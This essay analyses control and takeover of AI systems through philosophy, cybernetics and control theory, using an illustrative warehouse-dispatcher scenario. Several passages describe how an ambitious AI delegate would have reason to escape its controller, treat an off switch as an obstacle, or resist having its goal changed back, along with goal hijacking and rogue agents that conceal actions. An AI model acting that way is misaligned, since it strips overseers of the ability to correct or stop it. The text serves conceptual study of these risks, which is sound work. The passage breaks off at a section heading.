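# What it means to control or take over an AI system: control of components and control through goals

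## Two ways of controlling a system

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to determine what the system does or what it brings about. The word appears in regulation, company safety policies and warnings of catastrophe, mostly alongside "loss of control" or "takeover", and is often left undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even long treatments of losing control skip the question of what control is. Some of the confusion arises because there are two quite different ways to control anything with many parts. A controller can dictate what each part does, or can set a goal and let the parts work out how to reach it.

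The difference can be seen in a warehouse with an owner, 1,000 mobile robots and an AI dispatcher. The dispatcher is a program that takes a delivery target from the owner, such as getting all of today's orders to the northern depot by six o'clock, and decides which robot fetches what. Suppose two people break in on different days, a motor intruder and a target intruder. On Monday the motor intruder disconnects the dispatcher and himself sends every robot its motor commands, such as left wheel forward, right wheel back, lift or stop. On Tuesday, after everything has been repaired, the target intruder leaves the robots alone and changes one line in the dispatcher's settings, so that the delivery target names a depot she has rented. The dispatcher plans the night's work as competently as before, but the parcels go to her.

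Apart from the break-ins, this is close to what happens in practice. By mid-2025 Amazon had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities, and had announced an AI model called DeepFleet that would coordinate the fleet and improve its travel time by 10%. The company's technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes a more modest step, models that forecast how robots will move, which Amazon's engineers hope to use for better planning. In the warehouses it describes, a central coordinator issues tasks, and each robot has a goal location and can only go forward some number of places, turn, load, unload or wait.

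### The basic terms

A system is any collection of parts that someone treats as one thing. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of what AI provably cannot do, counts any non-empty part of the universe as a system. This breadth is useful because it covers the dispatcher alone, the warehouse, and the warehouse together with its staff and customers. A component is a part whose behaviour someone can set separately, such as a wheel motor, a robot, a number in the dispatcher's settings or, in a human organisation, an official or a soldier.

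"Agent" is harder to define, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports finding no standard definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes the textbook definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. That includes a lamp with a motion detector. For questions about control, an agent's actions must also aim at bringing something about. The goal is the state of the world, or set of states, that they aim at. Chin and colleagues define goals in nearly the same way, as desired states, and they use "desire" loosely enough that a company can want profits, and an AI can have goals, without anyone first settling whether the AI is conscious.

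The controller is the person, group or machine that controls a system. The dispatcher is both a controller and a controlled system, because it controls the robots and the owner controls it.

Control of components means determining what the parts of a system do, and it is total when the controller determines what every part does. Control through goals means determining what a system aims at and leaving it to work out the actions. Neither label is standard. The AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2022), uses "goal delegation" for something very close to control through goals, in which a controller gets an outcome by making it the target of something else's control. Lassiter and Bent cite two AI companies' definitions of an agent that both describe this arrangement. OpenAI's agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", so the user supplies the task. Anthropic's are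 language models that keep "control over how they accomplish tasks", so the model decides the steps.

The target intruder also controls a component, since the delivery target is a setting like any other. But she has to specify much less of the result than the motor intruder does. She writes one line, and the dispatcher works out the movements of 1,000 robots. The motor intruder has to work out those movements himself, which takes far more information about the floor than she needs.

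### Between the two ends

Most real control falls between these cases. A goal is a set of acceptable outcomes, which the controller can make larger or smaller. A robot sent to a spot ten places east and ten places north on an open grid can take any of 184,756 shortest routes. If it must reach the spot directly in front of it in one step, only one action on Amazon's list will do. A controller who hands out subgoals one step at a time is therefore close to controlling components. There is also no obvious lowest level at which goals give way to commands. For the dispatcher, "forward one place" is a command, but for the electronics in the robot's wheels it works as a goal, which they meet by adjusting the current.

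Rewards and limits on options also belong in the middle. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that sets its drivers' routes but does not steer the vehicles. The company promises a bonus for hitting a delivery target and imposes constraints, both of which change the situation in which the driver decides. A bonus influences only drivers who want the money, whereas a speed limiter or a locked gate restricts any driver, whatever he wants, for as long as it holds.

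In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger who orders a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car takes the order literally and stops where it is. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and looks for somewhere safe to stop. Under aligned control, it infers what the passenger hopes to achieve by stopping and acts to achieve that. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what would be best for the passenger in the long run, without needing an order.

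*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) builds on this list and describes a trade-off along it. Freedom to interpret orders lets a system avoid the harm that literal obedience can do, but it also makes the system's actions harder to predict and therefore harder to control. That seems right about actions but much less clear about results. The warehouse owner cannot predict which aisle a given robot will take and doesn't need to. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes a similar view in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He says he would not know what was going on in an Amazon warehouse, but he trusts someone to make its decisions in a way that serves goals he likes. This view depends heavily on that trust, because a visitor on the gallery of the owner's warehouse would see no difference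 on the floor after Tuesday's break-in.

Graded scales like Yampolskiy's have a long history in engineering. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operating undersea machines, with the levels of driving automation as a later example. Feng and colleagues propose five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. They treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action. Their scale measures how much the user takes part, which is not quite the same as what the user sets, because someone who only observes may have specified the goal in great detail beforehand.

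A controller can also combine methods from different points of the range. The owner sets the target, caps the robots' speed, keeps a stop button within reach and drives a stuck robot by hand. Proposals for controlling superintelligent AI also mix methods. Yampolskiy sorts the methods into capability control, which confines the system or adds shut-off mechanisms, and motivational control, which tries to give it aims that do no harm. He reports general agreement that capability control is a temporary measure at best. The target intruder might mix methods too, freezing the two robots nearest the alarm panel and leaving the other 998 to the dispatcher.

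### Three distinctions

Being able to control something differs from actually controlling it. Suppose the motor intruder gains access that would let him move every robot, but he sends no commands. He still has control under the definition in *Impossibility Results in AI*, where A controls B when A *can* influence B to reach the states A desires. Chin and colleagues also start from an ability, the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, but they add that someone must act to secure the result, so nobody controls the sunrise. They also separate what a system can do from what it will do. A heating plant may have enough power for a blizzard and still leave the room cold if its settings never let it run at full power. Both readings matter for safety, because a stop button protects nobody if its owner would never press it, and an intruder who could move the robots is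 a danger even before he does so.

The two kinds of control also tend to differ in how long they last. The motor intruder controls the robots only while his signals arrive. The target intruder can log off, and the dispatcher will keep sending parcels to her until somebody checks the settings. But the motor intruder may last for weeks if he changes all the passwords, and the target intruder will lose control quickly if the northern depot calls to ask where its parcels are. Brief control can also have lasting effects, since ten seconds at the motors is enough to drive 1,000 robots into the walls. Stix and colleagues (2025), whose scheme Uuk and colleagues summarise, grade losses of control by severity and by persistence, which they define as how hard the consequences are to interrupt.

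A stricter test of lasting control, which tsvibt calls control stability, is whether the control survives a change in how the controlled mind understands the world. For example, a householder who burns materials "high in phlogiston" to keep the house warm might learn about oxidation and go on burning the same materials for the same purpose. It is much less certain that an AI system's goals would survive as it learns more.

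People also confuse control of a system with control of the outcomes it affects. The owner may fully control the robots and still deliver nothing on a day when floods have closed the road. In an example from tsvibt, someone sets the thermostat to 90°F and switches on a window air-conditioner. The room gets hot anyway, but the furnace has to work noticeably harder, so the air-conditioner has real control over the furnace but almost none over the temperature. Much of Chin and colleagues' argument depends on this distinction. They argue that other writers usually use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI. Chin and colleagues are concerned instead that people may lose control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, and that AI could cause this by disruption alone, without gaining control of anything.

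### Four relations

Debates about AI and control concern several different pairings of controller and controlled, and each has a version at either end of the range.

| Relation | By controlling components | Through goals |
|---|---|---|
| People control an AI | An engineer checks and edits every order the dispatcher issues | The owner gives the dispatcher a delivery target |
| An intruder controls an AI | The intruder rewrites the dispatcher's orders one by one | The intruder replaces the delivery target |
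| An AI controls people or institutions | The dispatcher tells each human packer every movement over a headset | The dispatcher pays bonuses for targets that it has chosen |
| A small group controls a society through AI | The group has AI systems instruct each official and soldier | The group sets the aims of the AI systems that run ministries and markets |

Regulators are mostly concerned with people's control over AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which addresses humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model depends largely on its goals, but a working off switch can shut it down whatever those goals are.

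*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks identified by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. The first is "Agent Goal Hijack", in which an intruder redirects the agent's goals. The last, "Rogue Agents", doesn't require an intruder, because the agent itself conceals things and acts on its own direction.

Chin and colleagues summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's three-part division of AI control over people. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Only domination plainly involves an AI controlling people. Disenfranchisement gives it control of outcomes, and incapacitation need not give it any control.

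A small group that rules through AI has to control the AI, which in turn has to control everyone else. tsvibt calls this control transmission, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z, as a general commands privates through a commander. If the group loses control of the AI but the AI keeps control of everyone else, the AI controls a society on nobody's behalf.

### A provisional definition of takeover

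Takeover can be provisionally defined as a transfer of control to a new holder without the consent of those who held it. Both break-ins clearly fit this definition, but writers disagree about nearly every part of it in harder cases.

"Transfer" suggests that one side loses what the other gains, but tsvibt argues that control is not conserved. For example, two people who each throw a rock at a window at the same moment both break it. "A new holder" suggests a single winner. For roughly this reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers the term "loss of control" to "takeover" in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. He thinks "takeover" brings to mind one coordinated effort, when many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately, fight among themselves and still end up with all the power.

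Consent is the most difficult issue. In that essay Carlsmith does not count voluntary handovers as losses of control, though he places the cases that do count on a spectrum, according to how much power people had granted to the AIs and how much the AIs grabbed. Elsewhere he offers a first-pass definition of AI takeover that depends only on whether AIs that do not descend directly from human minds end up with most of the power or resources. If the owner lets the dispatcher choose its own delivery targets for years, until nobody on the staff could run the floor without it, no takeover has happened under the provisional definition. If a whole civilisation did the same, and most of its power ended up with AIs, that would be a takeover under the first-pass definition.

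## Philosophical accounts of control

Whether these cases count as takeovers depends partly on when one thing controls another, and philosophers have written little about that directly. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, complains that writers on action and free will tend to define some special kind of control, such as managerial or attentional control, while pursuing a different topic. The general accounts agree that controlling something takes more than causing it to happen, but they differ on what else it takes.

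### Causing and controlling

An avalanche determines what happens to a village in its path but doesn't control the outcome, to use an example from a reader's comment on tsvibt's essay. It would come down the same slope if the village were somewhere else, and it doesn't veer towards a village it is about to miss. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the same difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A pilot on the ground can correct a drone's course until it lands, but a gunner can't change a shell's course after firing it.

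Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, offers one account of what an avalanche lacks. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, a controller perceives the controlled system and can change its state in any way, even by destroying it. The system affects the controller only by changing that perception, so control runs in one direction. This account fits the motor intruder well but the warehouse owner less well, because he sees the floor mostly through the dispatcher's reports. If the dispatcher reported that every parcel had reached the northern depot, he would leave its settings alone, and the system he controls would in effect have determined what he does.

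Control is also an ability, and a single occasion is weak evidence about an ability. The philosopher J. L. Austin wrote that he missed a short putt but could have holed it in exactly those conditions. In *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, Dennett (2017) replies that no experiment could show this. At most, Austin could try ten similar putts and sink nine. The light, wind and dampness of the green would differ slightly each time, and those differences would make the test informative. Dennett also imagines a doll that plays bridge by always playing its highest card. It sometimes makes the right play, but it would have played the same card even if that were a blunder.

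Shepherd turns this idea into a measure. He holds that agents exercise control when they use their behaviour to serve a motivational state, normally an intention, whose content is a plan. In his example, Frankie, a hopeless batter, intends to hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits one. The result matches the plan, but Frankie was hardly in control, since he would probably have missed a ball an inch higher. Shepherd defines an agent's control over an intention as its rate of success across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances, relative to some standard of success. If Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 varied throws and hits it 11 times, his control is 0.11 by that standard. If 46 of his darts land within an inch of it and 82 within five inches, his control is 0.46 and 0.82 by those looser standards.

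The measure can be used to compare the two intruders' control only once their intention is specified. If both want the parcels at the rented depot, the target intruder has more control, because when a robot breaks down or a pallet blocks an aisle, the dispatcher replans for her, whereas the motor intruder has to notice and solve the problem himself. If both instead want a particular robot at a particular bay at 3.15, the motor intruder has more control. This dependence on intention is a reason to agree with Shepherd, who doubts that talk of an agent's "total control" refers to anything precise. Control of components can be total only relative to a list of components and the settings each can take.

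Another of Dennett's examples shows that someone can control a result without controlling which parts produce it. A space pirate will destroy the world unless someone correctly answers three questions on a gadget with buttons for the hands and pedals for the feet. After each question, a random quantum event determines whether the player must use a button or a pedal. Nobody could have predicted which limb would move, but the player controls the answers completely and deserves the credit for saving the world.

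### Acting through a delegate

Unlike Bill, who throws his own darts, the warehouse owner relies on something that itself exercises control. tsvibt's essay offers terms for describing such arrangements, although he doubts that he can define control itself. He tries several definitions, such as one element making another do something, and finds that each uses a word that is no clearer than "control". He ends up treating control as whatever answers questions like "What's controlling X?" In this sense, a desire for ice cream controls someone's walk because it explains why she chose that street.

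The reader who brought up the avalanche proposed a stricter definition, in which controlling a thing means holding some measurable property of it near a reference value despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. tsvibt replied that even if a mind consists of such control systems, nobody can yet identify them or say where their reference values come from. The same difficulty arises with trained AI systems, which may have no setting that corresponds to their goals.

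Altering the middle link of a chain does not always give control of the far end. In tsvibt's example, a programmer who only makes a piece of code run faster hardly controls what the code does, because it still does the same things. When control does reach the far end, the controller may use criterial delegation, setting a criterion that the delegate applies when it controls other things. Goal delegation is one kind of criterial delegation. tsvibt does not count setting a thermostat as goal delegation, because a goal has to be more than the target of a simple feedback loop, and a delegate with goals must have some breadth of control. By that standard the dispatcher, which can only move robots around one building, is arguably not a goal delegate either. Control through goals in the broad sense includes delegates with and without this breadth, but only those with it can find means that their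 controller never thought of.

*Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, Winning's paper on explanation in biology, makes a similar distinction. A closed-ended controller has a fixed relation between inputs and outputs. An open-ended controller selects an intervention because it is appropriate, and would have selected a different one if that had worked better. An engineer can check a closed-ended controller against a table of what it should do in each case, but nobody can write such a table for an open-ended controller. If somebody could, there would be little reason to use an open-ended controller.

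How safely a controller can delegate depends on whether it or the delegate is stronger. tsvibt calls one element superior to another when its control is, among other things, broader, deeper and more creative. Domination is control that preserves this superiority by cutting off the weaker element's access to some area, punishing it for gaining influence, or weakening it. He uses "cybernetic control" to mean criterial delegation by a mostly superior controller, as when a government subsidises and regulates an industry. Designing a car is mostly not cybernetic control, because a car doesn't control anything, although the designer's choice of axle thickness does set a target for the lathe in the factory.

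The controller can only be *mostly* superior, because delegating to something worse at everything would be pointless. In the central case, the delegate has more force in a few narrow areas, as the dispatcher has in planning routes for 1,000 robots, and the controller has more elsewhere. Delegates also differ in ambition, which tsvibt defines as how far their control would push the world if nothing stopped it. A delegate with little ambition rarely runs into its controller's restrictions, but almost any restriction hinders a very ambitious one, so getting free of the controller would help it towards nearly any goal it might have. This is probably why tsvibt finds satisficers, which stop at a result that is good enough, easier to dominate than optimisers, which keep looking for a better one.

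Delegation can still be safe despite these two points. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than its owner but poses no risk of escaping his control. The tension becomes serious when the controller lacks breadth or creativity and wants the delegate to supply it. An owner who asks an AI system to make his company as profitable as possible wants it to find opportunities in contracts, staffing and software that he would have missed. A system that can do this is no longer inferior to him in the ways that made cybernetic control work, and an off switch, which made no difference to a route planner, is now an obstacle to the system's target. tsvibt adds that a controller who relies on creativity gives up some control to whatever that creativity produces. He also sees a drawback in stable goals, which make a delegate more reliable but imply a breadth that is harder to dominate.

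Delegating control can increase how much a person could lose, even when the delegate has no goals of its own. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025), a dissertation on meaningful control of AI, illustrates this "control paradox" with a password manager. The password manager gives its user better control over all her accounts, but she can now lose them all by forgetting a single master key.

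Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have goals. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system is an intentional agent if there are good explanatory reasons to view it as one, whatever it is made of. Wood (2026), in a paper on autonomous weapons, assumes that current and near-future AI systems are not agents and merely execute processes. This disagreement matters little to the problem of escape, because a system that reliably gets around whatever blocks its target causes its controller the same trouble whether it is pursuing a goal or executing a process.

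### Messages, requests, threats and changed wants

Some of tsvibt's candidate definitions imply that a message controls anyone who reads it and revises her beliefs by her own rules of evidence, which he finds a little counterintuitive but thinks might be right. Shepherd's account avoids this result because a message has no intentions. But the sender does have intentions, and someone who tells a driver that the bridge ahead is closed can be fairly sure that she will turn round. How much control the sender has depends on how the driver would respond to a false warning. If she would check the traffic report and drive on, the sender can make her turn round only when the bridge really is closed. Being open to that sort of influence is part of freedom as Dennett understands it, because a free agent's choices respond to relevant changes in the world. A sender who also writes the traffic report has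 far more control over her, because a false warning would then pass her check.

tsvibt does not count a request to a free person as cybernetic control, because she can refuse and the person asking is not superior to her. A success rate can make it look like control all the same. If a neighbour has watered someone's plants on 99 of the 100 occasions when he asked, he seems to control the watering better than Bill controls his darts. But Shepherd requires a well-chosen set of circumstances. If the man asks on the day of her sister's wedding, or asks her to use bleach, she says no. Most of his apparent control was agreement between what he wanted and what she was willing to do anyway. Tests of an AI system's obedience have the same weakness if every order in them fits the aims that the system already has.

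A threat makes some of a person's options worse without changing what she wants. Kuilman's example is Yossarian, the American airman in the novel *Catch-22*, whose commanding officer raises the number of required missions whenever he gets close to going home. Yossarian controls his plane and the officer controls Yossarian, but only indirectly, so Yossarian could still fly away. tsvibt lists threats of punishment among the tools of domination, and admits that he has not fully separated being superior to someone from being able to threaten them. The two do seem separate, since a kidnapper with one hostage can extort money from a government that is stronger in every other way.

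Manipulation can change what a person wants, which leaves them nothing to resist. List gives three conditions for free will: the agent must be able to act on goals, must have alternatives, and must have causal control, meaning that its own intentional states make the difference to what it does. If a woman's friend has carefully cultivated her passion for gambling, she can still meet all three when she gambles. List does not require that people control everything that shaped their preferences, because nobody does. So she may be acting freely while her friend controls her. This is coherent if, as tsvibt holds, one party's control need not reduce another's.

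It is also hard to say what was wrong with the friend's method. Dennett points out that people influence their own desires with the same tools they use on other people's, such as reminders, admonishment and argument. His 2019 lecture suggests a possible limit on acceptable influence. The writer Sam Harris had remarked that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agrees, but says that loving one's strings includes protecting them from anyone who would pull them, and that this requires some privacy of thought. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory Kuilman explains, look instead at history and ask whether the agent's control over the action came about in the right way.

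The dispatcher fails Dennett's test because it does nothing to guard its delivery target. An AI system that passed the test would have kept out the intruder who changed the target, but it might also resist the owner when he tries to change it back on Wednesday morning.

### Meaningful human control

Fischer and Ravizza's theory has also shaped policy. They distinguish regulative control, the power to act or to do otherwise, from guidance control, which requires less. In Kuilman's illustration, a learner steers a car beside an instructor who can take over at any moment. The instructor has regulative control, and the learner has guidance control as long as she drives sensibly. Guidance control requires that whatever produces the action respond to reasons, so that different reasons would sometimes have led to a different action.

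The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaigning organisation, who used it when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. According to Wood, Moyes did little to explain it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven observed that policy-makers and designers still had no detailed theory of it, and built one from guidance control. The theory has two conditions, which Wood quotes. Under the tracking condition, a system must demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding in at least one relevant person. Neither condition requires a human to choose each action, so both are compatible with control through goals. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking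 condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

Wood objects that the demand for meaningful control is often underspecified, and that some versions of it are a "ban in disguise". Article 36 and Human Rights Watch want humans to control individual attacks. That would rule out anti-missile defences, which often fire without human involvement and which few people oppose. He also argues that tracking is too strict a requirement. If he sets his office thermostat to 72°F and forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room, the thermostat does not respond to the moral reason for turning up the heat, but he still controls it and the failure is his.

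Wood proposes that people set limits on a weapon beforehand instead of supervising it during an attack. A weapon with a range of five miles will not hit a city fifty miles away. A weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers is unacceptable near a building site, but a commander might use it in farmland at night, when the farmers are at home and the enemy's tanks are out. The loop that matters for Wood is the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, not the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

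Wood argues convincingly that control does not require someone to watch. A gunner who aims well can hit the same spot repeatedly, even though he cannot steer a shell in flight. It is less clear that limits set in advance are enough. Wood's examples are narrow devices whose worst behaviour their users can list beforehand, and he explicitly excludes systems that learn while in use. He also assumes that the people deploying them act in good faith. For a system given broader tasks, drawing up that list is the hard part. Part of the dispute is about what people are supposed to control. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions concern what the system does in its surroundings, which in this example is mainly where the bullets land.

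Kuilman doubts that designers can fully meet either condition. To satisfy tracking, they would have to know in advance which reasons will turn out to be relevant. Tracing is difficult because users differ widely in how well they understand what they are doing. Even knowing who caused what, and who knew what, does not settle whether a designer should be held responsible when a product encourages a user to act badly but does not force them to. Kuilman concludes that tracing needs norms about who ought to be responsible.

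### Whether control is good, and whether it exists

All these accounts treat control over machines as something worth having. Nyholm (2023), in *A new control problem?*, finds the same assumption in Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell's writing on AI and questions it. He argues that self-control is a virtue, but that it is wrong for one person to want complete control over another. The more a robot resembles a person, the more problematic it is, at least symbolically, to want complete control over it. But if controlling some form of AI amounts to controlling oneself, complete control may be virtuous. Nyholm's "new control problem" is the question of when complete control over AI is unambiguously good. Chin and colleagues cite a reply by Vacek (2023), who thinks limited yet considerable control over AIs is desirable.

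The argument from resemblance does not apply to the dispatcher, because the dispatcher does not resemble a person. It is a stronger objection to domination, since weakening a person or punishing her for gaining influence would plainly be wrong, and the same methods might wrong an AI system if it had interests of its own. But giving up a kind of control can be dangerous even when exercising it is wrong. The point about persons also applies, without any appeal to symbols, when a small group uses AI to rule everyone else, because the better the group controls its AI, the more completely it controls people.

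Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, go further and deny that anyone controls social systems. Building on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, they argue that such systems continually reproduce themselves, and that an outsider can "perturb" a system but never command it. Watson and Brezovec compare political systems to "turbulent ecologies" and call control a fantasy that is collapsing. They instead recommend "attunement", which means observing how a system operates and intervening in ways viable within its own logic.

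Chin and colleagues answer that attunement looks very much like control. Observing a system, shaping its conditions and nudging it towards a desired result is close to how the delivery company in their example steers its drivers through constraints and incentives. They see the disagreement as partly one of framing, and argue that without the word "control" we could not distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who cannot. Busseniers (2016), in *Is external control important for internal control?*, distinguishes external control, which tries to determine the environment completely, from internal control, which starts from one's own aspirations and looks for useful synergies with the environment. Watson and Brezovec have a strong case against external control but a much weaker one against internal control.

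The reply works only where the steering is reliable. If a central bank cuts interest rates and spending falls as often as it rises, the bank has affected the economy but not controlled it. Watson and Brezovec may therefore be right about many institutions, but only because each would have a low success rate at steering, which their general theory cannot establish in advance.

### Questions that analysis leaves open

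Some of these disputes cannot be settled by further facts. Wood and his opponents could agree about everything that happened in the cold office and still disagree about whether he had meaningful control of the thermostat. Which view to adopt then depends on what the term is used for, such as assigning blame after an accident or deciding which weapons to permit.

Other questions have answers, but reflecting on the concept of control is not enough to find them. tsvibt can explain why an ambitious delegate would have reason to escape, but finding out whether a particular AI system is ambitious in that sense requires studying that system. Shepherd can say what Bill's degree of control consists in, but someone has to count the darts to measure it. The motor intruder clearly has to specify more than the target intruder does, but it is impossible to work out from a definition of control how much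 more, or whether there are arrangements of the robots that neither intruder can produce.

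## Mathematical accounts of control

The motor intruder has to specify more than the target intruder, and how much more depends on how many commands each robot accepts. If each accepts 8, picking one takes three yes-or-no choices, or 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Full control of 1,000 robots then takes 3,000 bits at every step, enough to pick one of 2³⁰⁰⁰ joint commands. If the dispatcher's settings offer 16 delivery targets, the target intruder needs 4 bits once, while the motor intruder needs 30 million over a night of 10,000 steps.

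The 3,000 bits make it possible to issue any joint command. Some commands, such as "everyone stop", need far fewer. But the commands for a night of competent deliveries can't be shortened much, because each robot has to do something different from its neighbours.

The target intruder's short message can only select one of 16 targets. Given the same floor and the same orders, a dispatcher that plans consistently will do the same night's work each time it is given a particular target, so she can get only what it can and will do under one of those 16. If it can't find a route round a collapsed shelf, her parcels stay where they are. If it has a rule against delivering to addresses missing from the customer list, she gets nothing, even though the robots could have made the trip. An owner who can type instructions in English has many more options, but they are all still limited to what the dispatcher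 can and will do. The motor intruder is limited only by the robots themselves and his knowledge of the floor.

The movements that the target intruder leaves open depend on the dispatcher's program and on sensor readings of where the robots and pallets are.

### Requisite variety

The sensors matter because a controller has to respond differently as conditions change. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, worked out how many different responses a controller needs. His paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (1991, first published in 1958) concerns what he called the law of requisite variety.

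Ashby models control as a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in every cell. The controller sees the disturbance and then picks a column. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so any one response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. If a shift supervisor faces 12 kinds of fault and has 3 responses, he has to use at least one response for 4 or more of the faults, and those faults all end in different outcomes. At least 4 outcomes therefore remain possible, however he chooses. He needs at least 6 responses to reduce the possible outcomes to 2, and 12 to reduce them to 1.

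*Ashby Ch 11*, a commentary on the relevant chapter of Ashby's textbook, gives the general rule. With r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the supervisor's 12 faults and 3 responses leave at least log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits of variety, which is 4 outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Principia Cybernetica's entry on the subject, adds a term for buffering:

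V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety of the outcomes that matter, V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the responses. K is the variety that passive protection absorbs before anyone responds. For example, if the northern depot keeps spare stock, some late deliveries make no difference to its customers. One bit of buffering would halve the minimum number of outcomes the supervisor could achieve, from 4 to 2.

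The law gives a minimum, and a controller can easily do worse. For example, a supervisor who can't tell the faults apart won't know which of twelve responses to use.

The assumption about columns also fails for a stop button, a single response that turns every fault on the floor into the same outcome, a thousand stationary robots. Its column contains that outcome twelve times, so the law sets no minimum above 1. An off switch can therefore work against faults that nobody foresaw, while keeping deliveries on time takes a large repertoire of responses. This exception no longer holds if one of the faults is that somebody has disconnected the button.

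Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for being in control. They consider how many responses a controller has, how strong and fast those responses are, and whether the people in charge would actually use them. On their account, AI can upset the balance between responses and disturbances. A company that lays off staff because it wrongly expects AI to replace them has fewer responses than before, and a court that receives a flood of AI-generated fake evidence has more disturbances to deal with. Another of their conditions is that the goals of a system's parts agree well enough with the goals of the whole. The two conditions are closely connected when a controller delegates. The warehouse owner has far too few responses of his own to run the floor, so he relies on the dispatcher's, which count towards his control only while the dispatcher is working towards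 the owner's target.

### Reaching a state and holding it

Ashby's count leaves out how the parts of a system affect one another. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that covers autopilots and power grids, accounts for these effects. The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at a given moment, and an input is a number that the controller chooses. The reachable set is the set of states that the system can be brought to from a given starting state with the available inputs. In the standard sense, a system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second in finite time.

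Suppose a robot moves along a straight track. Its state is two numbers, its speed and its position, and its controller has only one input, a push. At each step the robot's new speed is its old speed plus the push, and its new position is its old position plus its old speed. The robot starts at rest at position 0, and the controller has to bring it to position 5 with a speed of 3. A push of 5 gives it a speed of 5 while it is still at position 0. A push of −2 then slows it to 3, and its earlier speed of 5 moves it to position 5. In the same way, a push of q followed by a push of p − q brings the robot to any speed p and position q. The controller can set both numbers with one input because the push changes the speed and the speed changes the position.

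The engineer Rudolf Kalman found a general test of controllability for systems like this one, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old numbers and the input. Let B be the immediate effect of one unit of input, and let A be the rule for how the state changes without input. The effect of the input is B at first, AB one step later, A²B a step after that, and so on. For a state of n numbers and a single input, the system is controllable exactly when the n columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B are independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. For the robot, B is (1, 0), because a push changes only the speed at first, and AB is (1, 1), because a step later that speed has also changed the position. Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the robot is controllable.

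Suppose the first number is still the first robot's speed, but the second is now the position of another robot, which is parked and receives no signal. Neither number affects the other. B and AB are both (1, 0), so the test fails, and no sequence of pushes will move the second robot.

A controller that sends the same push to two identical moving robots can't steer their speeds separately either, because the difference between the speeds never changes. But if friction takes a tenth of one robot's speed at every step, B is (1, 1) and AB is (1, 0.9), which are linearly independent. From rest, a push of 10 followed by a push of −9 then leaves the robot with friction standing still and the other moving at speed 1. A single input can therefore steer unconnected parts separately if they respond to it differently.

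Kalman's test gives only a yes or no answer, and it assumes that inputs can be any size. If the friction took a thousandth instead of a tenth, separating the two speeds by 1 in two steps would need a push of 1,000. One broadcast signal could in principle set the speeds of 1,000 robots to any values within 1,000 steps, as long as each had slightly different friction, but no motor could deliver the pushes. The controller would also have to choose 1,000 numbers very precisely. Using fewer inputs therefore requires more time and precision.

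Reaching a state also differs from holding it. The robot that arrived at position 5 with a speed of 3 will be at position 8 a step later, whatever the next push, because its next position depends on the speed it already has. It can hold only states with zero speed. To stop it at position 5, the controller pushes by 5, then by −5, and then stops pushing. Engineers call a region of states controlled invariant if, from every state inside it, some input keeps the system inside. Keeping an AI system within safe limits requires a region like this, and a test that shows only that the system can reach a safe state doesn't establish one.

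### Ensuring and preventing

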